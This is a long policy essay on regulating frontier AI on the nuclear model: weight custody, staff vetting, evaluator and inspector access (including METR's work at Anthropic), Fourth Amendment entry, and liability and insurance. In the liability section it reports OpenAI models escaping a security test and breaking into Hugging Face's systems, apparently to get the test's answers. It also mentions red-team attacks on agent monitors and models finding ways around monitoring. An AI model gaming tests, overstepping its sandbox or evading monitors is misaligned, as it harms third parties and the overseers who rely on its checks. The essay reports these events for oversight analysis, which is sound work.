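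Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these. It argues that a chatbot may express an opinion that its user and everyone at the company rejects, so it is odd to treat its answers as one person's message to another, but accepts that some laws on weights could violate the First Amendment. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also examine whether weights are protected expression, which depends largely on how far they are functional rather than expressive.

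Whether weights count as protected speech probably matters less for rules on custody than for rules on publication. A company that keeps its weights secret is not trying to communicate them to anyone, so requiring it to encrypt them and admit inspectors would hardly restrict its speech. A ban on publishing weights would face a much stronger challenge, because the developer wants other people to have and study them.

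Even then, a license could survive if Congress designed it carefully. Mark and Scher think courts would treat approval before release as an "administrative prior restraint", which is permissible with the right procedures. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building such protections into any licensing scheme because nobody knows how courts will classify weights. The government's 2026 review of models gives developers no appeal, so it would probably do badly under that test.

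### Secrecy from creation

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson consider whether a model could be Restricted Data, nuclear information that is classified from the moment it exists. An answer that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might well be Restricted Data, even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. The weights might also qualify if they contained the information and anyone who had them could retrieve it. For a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only such answers would be classified.

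The main precedent is again weak. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, which Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication, accepting that the danger lay in bringing the concepts together. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional. Secrecy failed because someone else published similar material, and a license on one copy of a model may fail because someone else could publish a substitute.

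If a court found that a model's weights were Restricted Data, every engineer with access to them would need a clearance. If the model was open-weight, thousands of people who had already downloaded it might be holding secret data. Existing law covers only nuclear subjects, so a model that could design a pathogen or break into a bank would fall outside it unless it also contained nuclear secrets.

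Congress could create a similar category for AI. Mark and Scher regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent, but they warn that classifying research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be difficult for a general advance in training methods, whose effects might not appear for years. Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps, such as obtaining fissile material, which a bomb maker still needs and the state already controls.

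### What the state would have to pay

The US government took ownership of fissile material in 1946, before a private industry existed, so it had few owners to compensate. AI companies already own their weights. If the government took them, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation", and it would probably need authority from Congress first. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no law authorized it.

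Courts would very likely treat secret weights as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. Compensation is usually based on fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay, not what the owner spent. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and would earn $4 billion in profit before competitors caught up. The government might owe close to $4 billion for exclusive control of it in the first week, but much less a year later.

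The government would owe the developer less if it took only a copy of the weights, which it could not do with uranium. The developer could keep selling access to the model, so its loss would be closer to a license fee. Federal law similarly entitles patent owners to reasonable compensation when the government uses their inventions without permission. But if a foreign spy then stole the government's copy, the developer could claim that its secret had become worthless.

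Security rules are much cheaper for the state than seizure. Governments can usually regulate property without paying for it, unless the rules destroy most of its value or upset expectations that the owner reasonably relied on. In the *Monsanto* case, the company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. A developer that trains a model after Congress has passed a licensing law would similarly find it hard to object to the terms. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify exactly what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins.

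### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

People who find the nuclear comparison useful usually start by pointing to chips. A company needs a very large number of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and very few firms can make them. Belfield calculated that each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The data centers are also large, expensive and hard to hide. On this view, a regulator could supervise frontier AI by watching five to ten companies.

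Belfield's argument depends on frontier models continuing to need vast computing power, and he acknowledged that better algorithms or ways of spreading training across many sites would weaken it. The evidence is mixed. The most capable models still require resources that few companies have. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that only a giant company can train today will take one-eighth as much computing in two years. More companies could then build a model with a particular dangerous ability, even if few remain at the frontier.

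In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree that nuclear weapons and AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, but think they have few other important similarities. A power station can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb, so inspectors can look for enrichment beyond civilian levels. Inspectors have no comparable way to separate peaceful AI models from harmful ones, because the same model may help a chemist design a drug or a poison. Private companies also do most AI development. In 2023 they produced 51 notable models, while governments produced two.

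AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The article argues that chips do not qualify, because smugglers already move them and China may learn to make its own. It adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how good it is compared with the alternatives. It recommends relying on technical standards and on the agencies that already regulate particular uses of AI.

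These objections are stronger against a plan to stop other countries from developing AI than against a domestic license that requires a few American companies to guard their best models. For such a license to be useful, the newest weights need only be scarce enough to be worth stealing, and the companies' spending on security suggests that they are. The government licenses laboratories that keep pathogens, even though pathogens occur in nature and, like weights, have no sharp line between peaceful and harmful uses.

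Chip scarcity could also help the government enforce such a license. Belfield proposes that a regulator could refuse advanced chips to a developer that would not accept its terms. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply at the right points in the supply chain.

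## Clearances and inspections at AI developers

An engineer who works with a model every day may already have permission to use its weights, so barriers against hackers do little to stop that engineer from stealing them. No American law requires AI companies to vet employees with this access. Some AI company employees hold security clearances, but clearances cover government secrets, and most people with access to the weights probably don't have one.

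### Who holds a clearance

Employees with clearances mostly work on government contracts. Google has handled classified data for years. In January 2025 OpenAI said that researchers with clearances would advise the national laboratories on using its models for nuclear security work. The Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million that June, and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same maximum value in July. The companies don't publish how many of their staff hold clearances.

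A company can't get more security clearances simply by applying for them. Under the federal rules on industrial security, an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company because it needs classified information for a contract. The government then examines the company's owners and clears its senior managers. After that, the company may request clearances only for employees who need classified information for their work, and it may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Commercial model weights aren't classified, so a company can't justify a clearance on the grounds that an employee guards them.

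The NRC avoids this problem at the uranium plants by requiring a separate approval for work near the uranium, even for workers who see no secrets. AI companies have no equivalent approval for work near model weights.

### A full clearance or a lighter check

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help AI companies vet their staff. The last two rows of the table are inferences from how each check works.

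| | Full clearance | Tailored investigation | Name screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The standard investigation, then continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records | Selected parts of that investigation, such as ties to foreign intelligence | A search of security databases |
| Who decides on access | The government decides on eligibility | The company, after seeing the findings | The company, after a pass or fail |
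| Foreign citizens | Not eligible | Possibly eligible | Possibly eligible |
| New powers needed | An extension of existing clearances to work outside federal contracts | New legal authority and procedures | An agency to run it |
| Likely to catch | Hidden debts, lies and foreign ties | Known or discoverable intelligence ties | People already in a database |
| Likely to miss | Someone who changes sides later and leaves no record of it | Greed, grievances and carelessness | Any spy the authorities don't know about |

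Delay is a bigger obstacle to full clearances than cost. In 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, and the agency that runs the investigations had a substantial backlog. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a new researcher could spend most of a closed model's useful lead waiting for permission to work on it. At roughly $5,500 per thorough investigation, clearing 3,000 people who work near a company's weights would cost $16.5 million, far less than training a frontier model.

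The citizenship rule would do the most damage. Among leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some of the researchers from China have since become American citizens, but the rule would still exclude a large part of the workforce. Mitch and colleagues warn that the rule could slow the development of advanced AI.

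A deeper investigation at hiring is also unlikely to stop the typical thief. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and in 2022 began copying files about its AI chips and data centers. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he were there. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The charges didn't involve model weights, but someone could copy weights in much the same way if nothing limited the data leaving the building. Investigators in 2019 would probably have found nothing against him. Later checks might have turned up his second job at a Chinese start-up, and better monitoring of his laptop might have caught the copying.

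Any check of a large staff also flags innocent people. Suppose that three of the 3,000 people near the weights work for a foreign government, and that a check catches one spy in three but wrongly flags one honest employee in 100:

- spies flagged: 3 × 1/3 = 1
- honest employees flagged: 2,997 × 1/100 ≈ 30

Only one of the 31 people flagged would be a spy. If the company dismissed them all, it would lose 30 honest employees and still employ two spies. A pass-or-fail answer from a database is therefore risky unless employees can appeal, because the company can't see why someone failed.

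On balance, regular, tailored checks on everyone with access to the weights look better than full clearances for all of them. These checks would cover foreign researchers, who would otherwise have to leave the work or go unchecked. Full clearances make more sense for the few security staff who need classified intelligence about who is trying to break in.

### Employment rights and foreign investors

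Companies that want to vet staff more strictly face legal limits. California bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Federal law generally forbids discrimination by national origin, and protects citizens, permanent residents and refugees from discrimination by citizenship, with exceptions for requirements that the government imposes. A company that decided on its own to keep Chinese-born staff away from the weights could therefore lose a lawsuit. It would have a much better defense if it were following a license condition.

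Employees would have some grounds to object to a government background check. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld background checks on scientists who worked for a private university at a NASA laboratory. The Court emphasized that the government was managing its own operations. Staff at a wholly private AI company could argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to them, though the danger of theft would strengthen the government's case.

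Foreign investors raise a similar concern about the company as a whole. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. An investor with a small stake and no board seat has little access to secrets, but a company that needs more funding has a reason to keep its investors happy. A federal committee can review foreign investments that give access to sensitive technology. The NRC examines foreign influence at a uranium plant more broadly, but an AI company faces that kind of examination only if it seeks permission to handle classified information. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures recommended by RAND with existing technical standards and found no detailed standard for some of them, including vetting investors.

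### What companies do and what they ask for

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorize access to its weights. Yet the company acknowledged that the security standard it adopted that month did not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders, a group that included anyone with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. These are the people a vetting scheme would most need to cover. OpenAI advertised in 2024 for someone to investigate insider risks. According to Mitch and colleagues, few details are public about how AI companies vet staff, so it is hard to say whether any of them does it well.

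The experts whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. One expert wanted fewer technical details about particular attacks, which companies can often collect themselves, and more analysis that could guide executives' decisions. Anthropic has asked for faster clearances so that its staff can receive such intelligence.

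Clearances alone aren't enough, because a cleared manager who reads a classified warning can't pass it on to the uncleared engineers who would have to act on it. Mitch and colleagues also suggest declassified summaries that describe the threat without revealing how the government learned of it.

### Four kinds of access

Outsiders now examine AI companies in several ways, but most of them were not designed to check who can copy the weights.

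| | What outsiders can examine | Who arranges it | What it shows about custody of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test | What a model can do, for up to 30 days before it goes to partners | The developer and federal agencies | Very little |
| Outside evaluator | Internal data, models and staff | The developer and the evaluator | Something, if the evaluator studies security |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | Unknown until the contracts are public |
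| Penetration test | The company's network, as an attacker would see it | The developer, sometimes with a federal agency | Whether a particular attack would succeed |

All four depend on the developer's agreement, and the government test does not examine how the developer stores the weights.

A penetration test, in which friendly hackers try to break in, gives the most direct evidence about security. Staff normally don't know when the attack will come, unlike the guards in an exercise at a uranium plant. Commercial tests usually last two to three months. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months testing another agency, long enough for its team to imitate a patient foreign spy. Some government teams can also copy methods known only from classified intelligence. They already test defense contractors for free, and Mitch and colleagues propose offering AI companies the same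 service.

The companies may refuse because they fear for their trade secrets, or because a weakness officials find could lead to more regulation. The government may also lack testers, since cuts in early 2025 reduced CISA's team. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens. This would build trust but give up the element of surprise.

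### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has had deeper access to AI companies than any other outside group whose work is public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other nonpublic material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models in early 2026, including the models' raw written reasoning. Then, from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

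METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data covered the main stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

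METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores:

speed-up = yearly gain since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain before October 2025 ≈ 1.9

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

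METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is fair, because an account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to every competitor. But the redactions prevent readers from checking the most important part of the argument, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

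The access did expose a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no outsider could otherwise have seen. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate of just under double and a higher figure considered plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

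The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR inspected research speed rather than security questions such as who could copy the weights. But its work shows that a small outside team can read a company's private records, challenge its public account and publish the disagreement. An NRC inspector can do more with the same access, because the inspector compares findings with a license and can start a case that ends in a fine.

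### Is METR independent enough?

AP (2026) described METR as an independent monitoring group, but Gyges (2026) rejects that description in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that its team is too small, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

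The point about authority is the hardest to answer. The concern that METR is too friendly with Anthropic is reasonable, but METR's published work is evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

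In October Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms for the November assessment were broader and let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public.

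Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but even they have sometimes failed to use them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found serious weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023 but, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

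### The auditors due by 31 December

Under the September accord, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". If that reading is right, a company could meet the pledge with an evaluator like METR, an ordinary consulting firm, or perhaps an auditor who sees only written policies.

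Anthropic is working with a range of evaluators, including METR; SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats; and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell AI services built on Anthropic's models. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI auditors.

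There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants also cut their pollution. The six AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, though the published schedule doesn't require it.

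### What a resident inspector could check

An inspector with an office at an AI company could check many of the practices that protect weights. He or she could:

- compare the list of people with access to the weights with their vetting files;
- see whether people who have left the company or changed jobs have lost their access;
- try to send a large dummy file out of the protected network;
- search the company's servers for copies missing from its register;
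- watch how staff respond to an alarm.

Sampling works well for careless practice and badly for a single spy. If a fraction *f* of access permissions is improper and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2 percent of records are improper, a random check of 100 will find at least one improper record about 87 percent of the time. But if one person out of 3,000 is a spy, a random sample of 100 people will include the spy only about 3 percent of the time, and even then the spy's paperwork might be in order.

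The inspector would have no accepted way to measure several more important things. No test shows that nobody has ever copied a file. RAND's security levels describe the attackers a company should be able to stop, but they have no official pass-or-fail examination. The model's danger is also becoming harder to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An inspector at Lynchburg can compare a tank's contents with a limit in the license, whereas METR's experts spent eleven weeks on one question and ended with a range from 1.3 to 3.

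The company's own AI systems also need inspection, because they work on the same networks as its staff. METR's *Updates* page describes two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor these AI agents, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found weaknesses the companies hadn't known about. A resident inspector would need the skill to do this kind of work regularly, since each new model may find ways around the monitoring that the last one didn't.

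### Pay, capture and leaks

People with that skill are expensive to hire. Ordinary federal salaries top out just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. METR secured about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, so donors can pay for some independent expertise. A regulator could ask Congress for a special pay scale, or charge the companies fees, as the NRC does.

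Inspectors may go easy on a company because they hope to work there later or have become friends with its staff. The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site. An AI regulator could use much shorter postings and ban inspectors from joining a company they had recently inspected. The ban would make recruitment harder, because the prospect of a later job in industry helps attract experts to a badly paid post.

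Inspectors also create a new way for secrets to leak. In March 2026 thieves stole an API key that METR used to run publicly available models. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they used $600,000 of credits and that nobody noticed for weeks. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

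An evaluator is an attractive target because it may know several competitors' secrets. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Giving evaluators developer-issued laptops reduces the danger because confidential files can stay on the developer's network, but evaluators still remember what they learn and can leak the methods behind a model in conversation. Like the June order in the Federal Register, a licensing law would need precautions against dishonest insiders. Inspectors should pass checks at least as strict as those for the developer's own engineers.

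### The legal power to enter

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has generally required government inspectors to get a warrant before entering the private areas of a business without its consent. The main exception is for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can't reasonably expect to be free of inspection. A 1987 ruling about a junkyard allows warrantless inspections in these industries only if the government has a substantial interest, a good reason for inspecting without a warrant, and rules that limit when inspectors may come and what they may look at.

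In 2015, when the Court refused to extend this exception to hotels, it counted only four industries that it had ever recognized as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI developers would have difficulty qualifying today. No federal law regulates them in detail, and the president's June order disclaims any authority to require permits.

A new industry can fall within the exception that allows inspections without a warrant. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court considered how thorough and regular the regulation was. It refused to make the regulation's age decisive, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could then never be inspected without a warrant. Congress could therefore probably bring AI developers within the exception by passing a detailed licensing law, but a bare right of entry added to some other law would be a weaker basis. The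 hotel ruling also helps supporters of a licensing law, because the Court observed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public, and government lawyers could more easily argue that frontier models do.

If the exception did not apply, inspectors could still get warrants without suspecting a crime. In 1978 the Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant but could obtain one by showing that a neutral inspection plan had selected the business. Such warrants would suit an occasional visit to a data center but would be a clumsy basis for an inspector who works there every day.

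A license offers a simpler route because the company agrees to inspection when it applies, but the government can't attach whatever condition it likes. In 2021 the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land. It also said that the government may generally require access for health and safety inspections in return for a permit, as long as the access is reasonably related to the risk. Requiring a company to let inspectors into the systems that hold the weights would probably meet that test, but requiring it to let them read every employee's messages might not.

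METR works at Anthropic only with the company's consent, so Anthropic could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require the company's agreement. A subpoena can compel documents and testimony, which could give legislators the evidence missing from METR's assessment, but it would not put an inspector inside the company.

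## Liability and insurance for AI catastrophes

Inspectors can make it less likely that someone steals or misuses a frontier model, but they can't rule it out. Congress has created a fund for victims of reactor accidents but not for victims of an AI disaster, who today would have to sue under ordinary law. That law varies by state, and what victims recovered would depend on what they could prove and how much money the defendant had.

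### Who would pay today

Most victims would start with a negligence claim, which requires proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their harm. A developer could still be liable even if its security was as good as its competitors'. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable for not carrying working radios, which few tugs had at the time.

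Product liability could be easier for victims because it focuses more on a defect in the product than on the maker's conduct. But courts are unsure whether AI models are products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Leake Andersson. Congress has not passed the bill.

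Victims have a harder case if the model was stolen. Product liability generally applies to goods that a company puts on the market, and the developer did not market the stolen copy. In a negligence case, the developer would argue that the thief's crime caused the harm. Courts often accept this argument if the crime was unforeseeable, but usually reject it if the missing precaution should have prevented that kind of crime. Developers' safety plans discuss theft of weights, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable. Florida's ruling on the anthrax letters also favors the victims. The developer's position would improve if the thief sold the copy and the buyer used it a year later in a way nobody had predicted.

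The thief would be liable too, but victims may never identify a criminal gang, and a foreign government can usually claim immunity in American courts.

Even a victim who wins a lawsuit cannot collect more than the company has. A developer with $10 billion in assets has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster as a $100 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. Contracts also reduce what business customers can recover, though they don't bind people who never agreed to them. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

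In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. The two companies had no contract that covered the damage, and it was unclear who owed what even though the harm was small. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case.

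### The suits of 2026

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for young users. The cases could establish how far consumer law applies to model design, but they concern conversations with ordinary users, so they may do little to clarify liability for a stolen copy of a model.

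On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

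That law suits the nonprofits' purpose because it lets a court forbid a practice before it causes a disaster. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it had to spend resources to counter the practice, which gives the nonprofits a plausible argument. They can't win damages under the law, so even if they won, there would be no fund for future victims. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry that legislators have chosen not to stop.

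### What insurers cover and exclude

Most businesses' existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover some AI losses by default. But more than 60 insurers filed for permission to exclude AI in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could then lose coverage merely because a plaintiff's complaint alleged that AI was used. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but has no current plans to use them.

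Specialist insurers sell AI coverage, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's October prospectus warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

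The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about chatbots that give customers wrong information, but a market that sells $50 million policies is much further from covering a catastrophe.

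### Strict liability and near misses

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for extending the rule to frontier AI, partly because victims can't prove negligence without seeing design and safety decisions that are hidden from them.

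The institute's model bill for US states, Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would apply if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Developers could not shift the cost to customers by contract. A developer that published its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

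The bill has no clause on stolen weights. Its general rule covers "all catastrophic harm" from a frontier model, which seems to include harm from a stolen copy, but the activity it declares dangerous is developing, training and releasing a model. If the general rule does apply, the bill treats a developer whose weights were stolen more harshly than one that gave them away, because only the developer that gave them away gets the five-year limit. The bill would make claims easier to win, but it does not require insurance, so a company might be unable to pay them.

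OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would move the law in the opposite direction. The bill would protect developers from liability for similarly large harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless would then pay nothing for a disaster, although it might still have to pay for a small accident.

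The legal scholar Gabriel Weil offered a remedy for disasters too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay in advance for the risk it took. In simplified form:

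punitive damages = expected harm beyond what the company could pay ÷ chance of a near miss that reaches court

Suppose that releasing a model creates $100 million of such expected harm, and that the chance of a near miss is one in 20. The punitive damages would be $2 billion. The prospect of owing that sum gives the company a reason to prevent a catastrophe that it could never pay for.

The formula would be difficult to apply because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about how likely it is. The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the actual damages would be acceptable. If the near miss did $50 million of damage, that guideline would allow about $450 million, less than a quarter of what the formula requires. A regulator's fine would avoid that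 particular limit but would need a new law.

### Making developers buy insurance

Requiring insurance would address the problem of companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. It might also improve safety, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to check its customers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites American car insurers, which pay for independent crash testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model.

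Insurers have not always filled this role well. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of demanding better security. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. Nuclear insurers have a better record. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that they work hard to assess each reactor site and appear to successfully price the risk they bear, although policy limits protect them from the largest losses.

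The difference probably arose because cyber insurers never acquired the tools to look inside their customers' networks. An AI insurer without access to the developer's systems would have to rely on a questionnaire, and compulsory insurance would then add a cost without improving safety much. A legislature can also force developers to buy insurance more easily than it can force insurers to sell it.

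### Six companies and $16 billion

An industry pool could supply more money than insurers are willing to risk. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed holding frontier developers strictly liable for the worst incidents, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Victims could claim only against the developer, as they can only against the reactor's owner under the Price-Anderson Act. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI coverage, and co-authors from insurers and AI companies published a report that sketched a similar arrangement. About $500 million of private coverage would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. AIUC, which Trout has since joined, would benefit from a larger market for such insurance.

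The cover that all American reactor owners supply together, slightly more than $16 billion according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a useful yardstick. If the six companies in the September accord had to match it in equal shares:

$16 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $2.7 billion each

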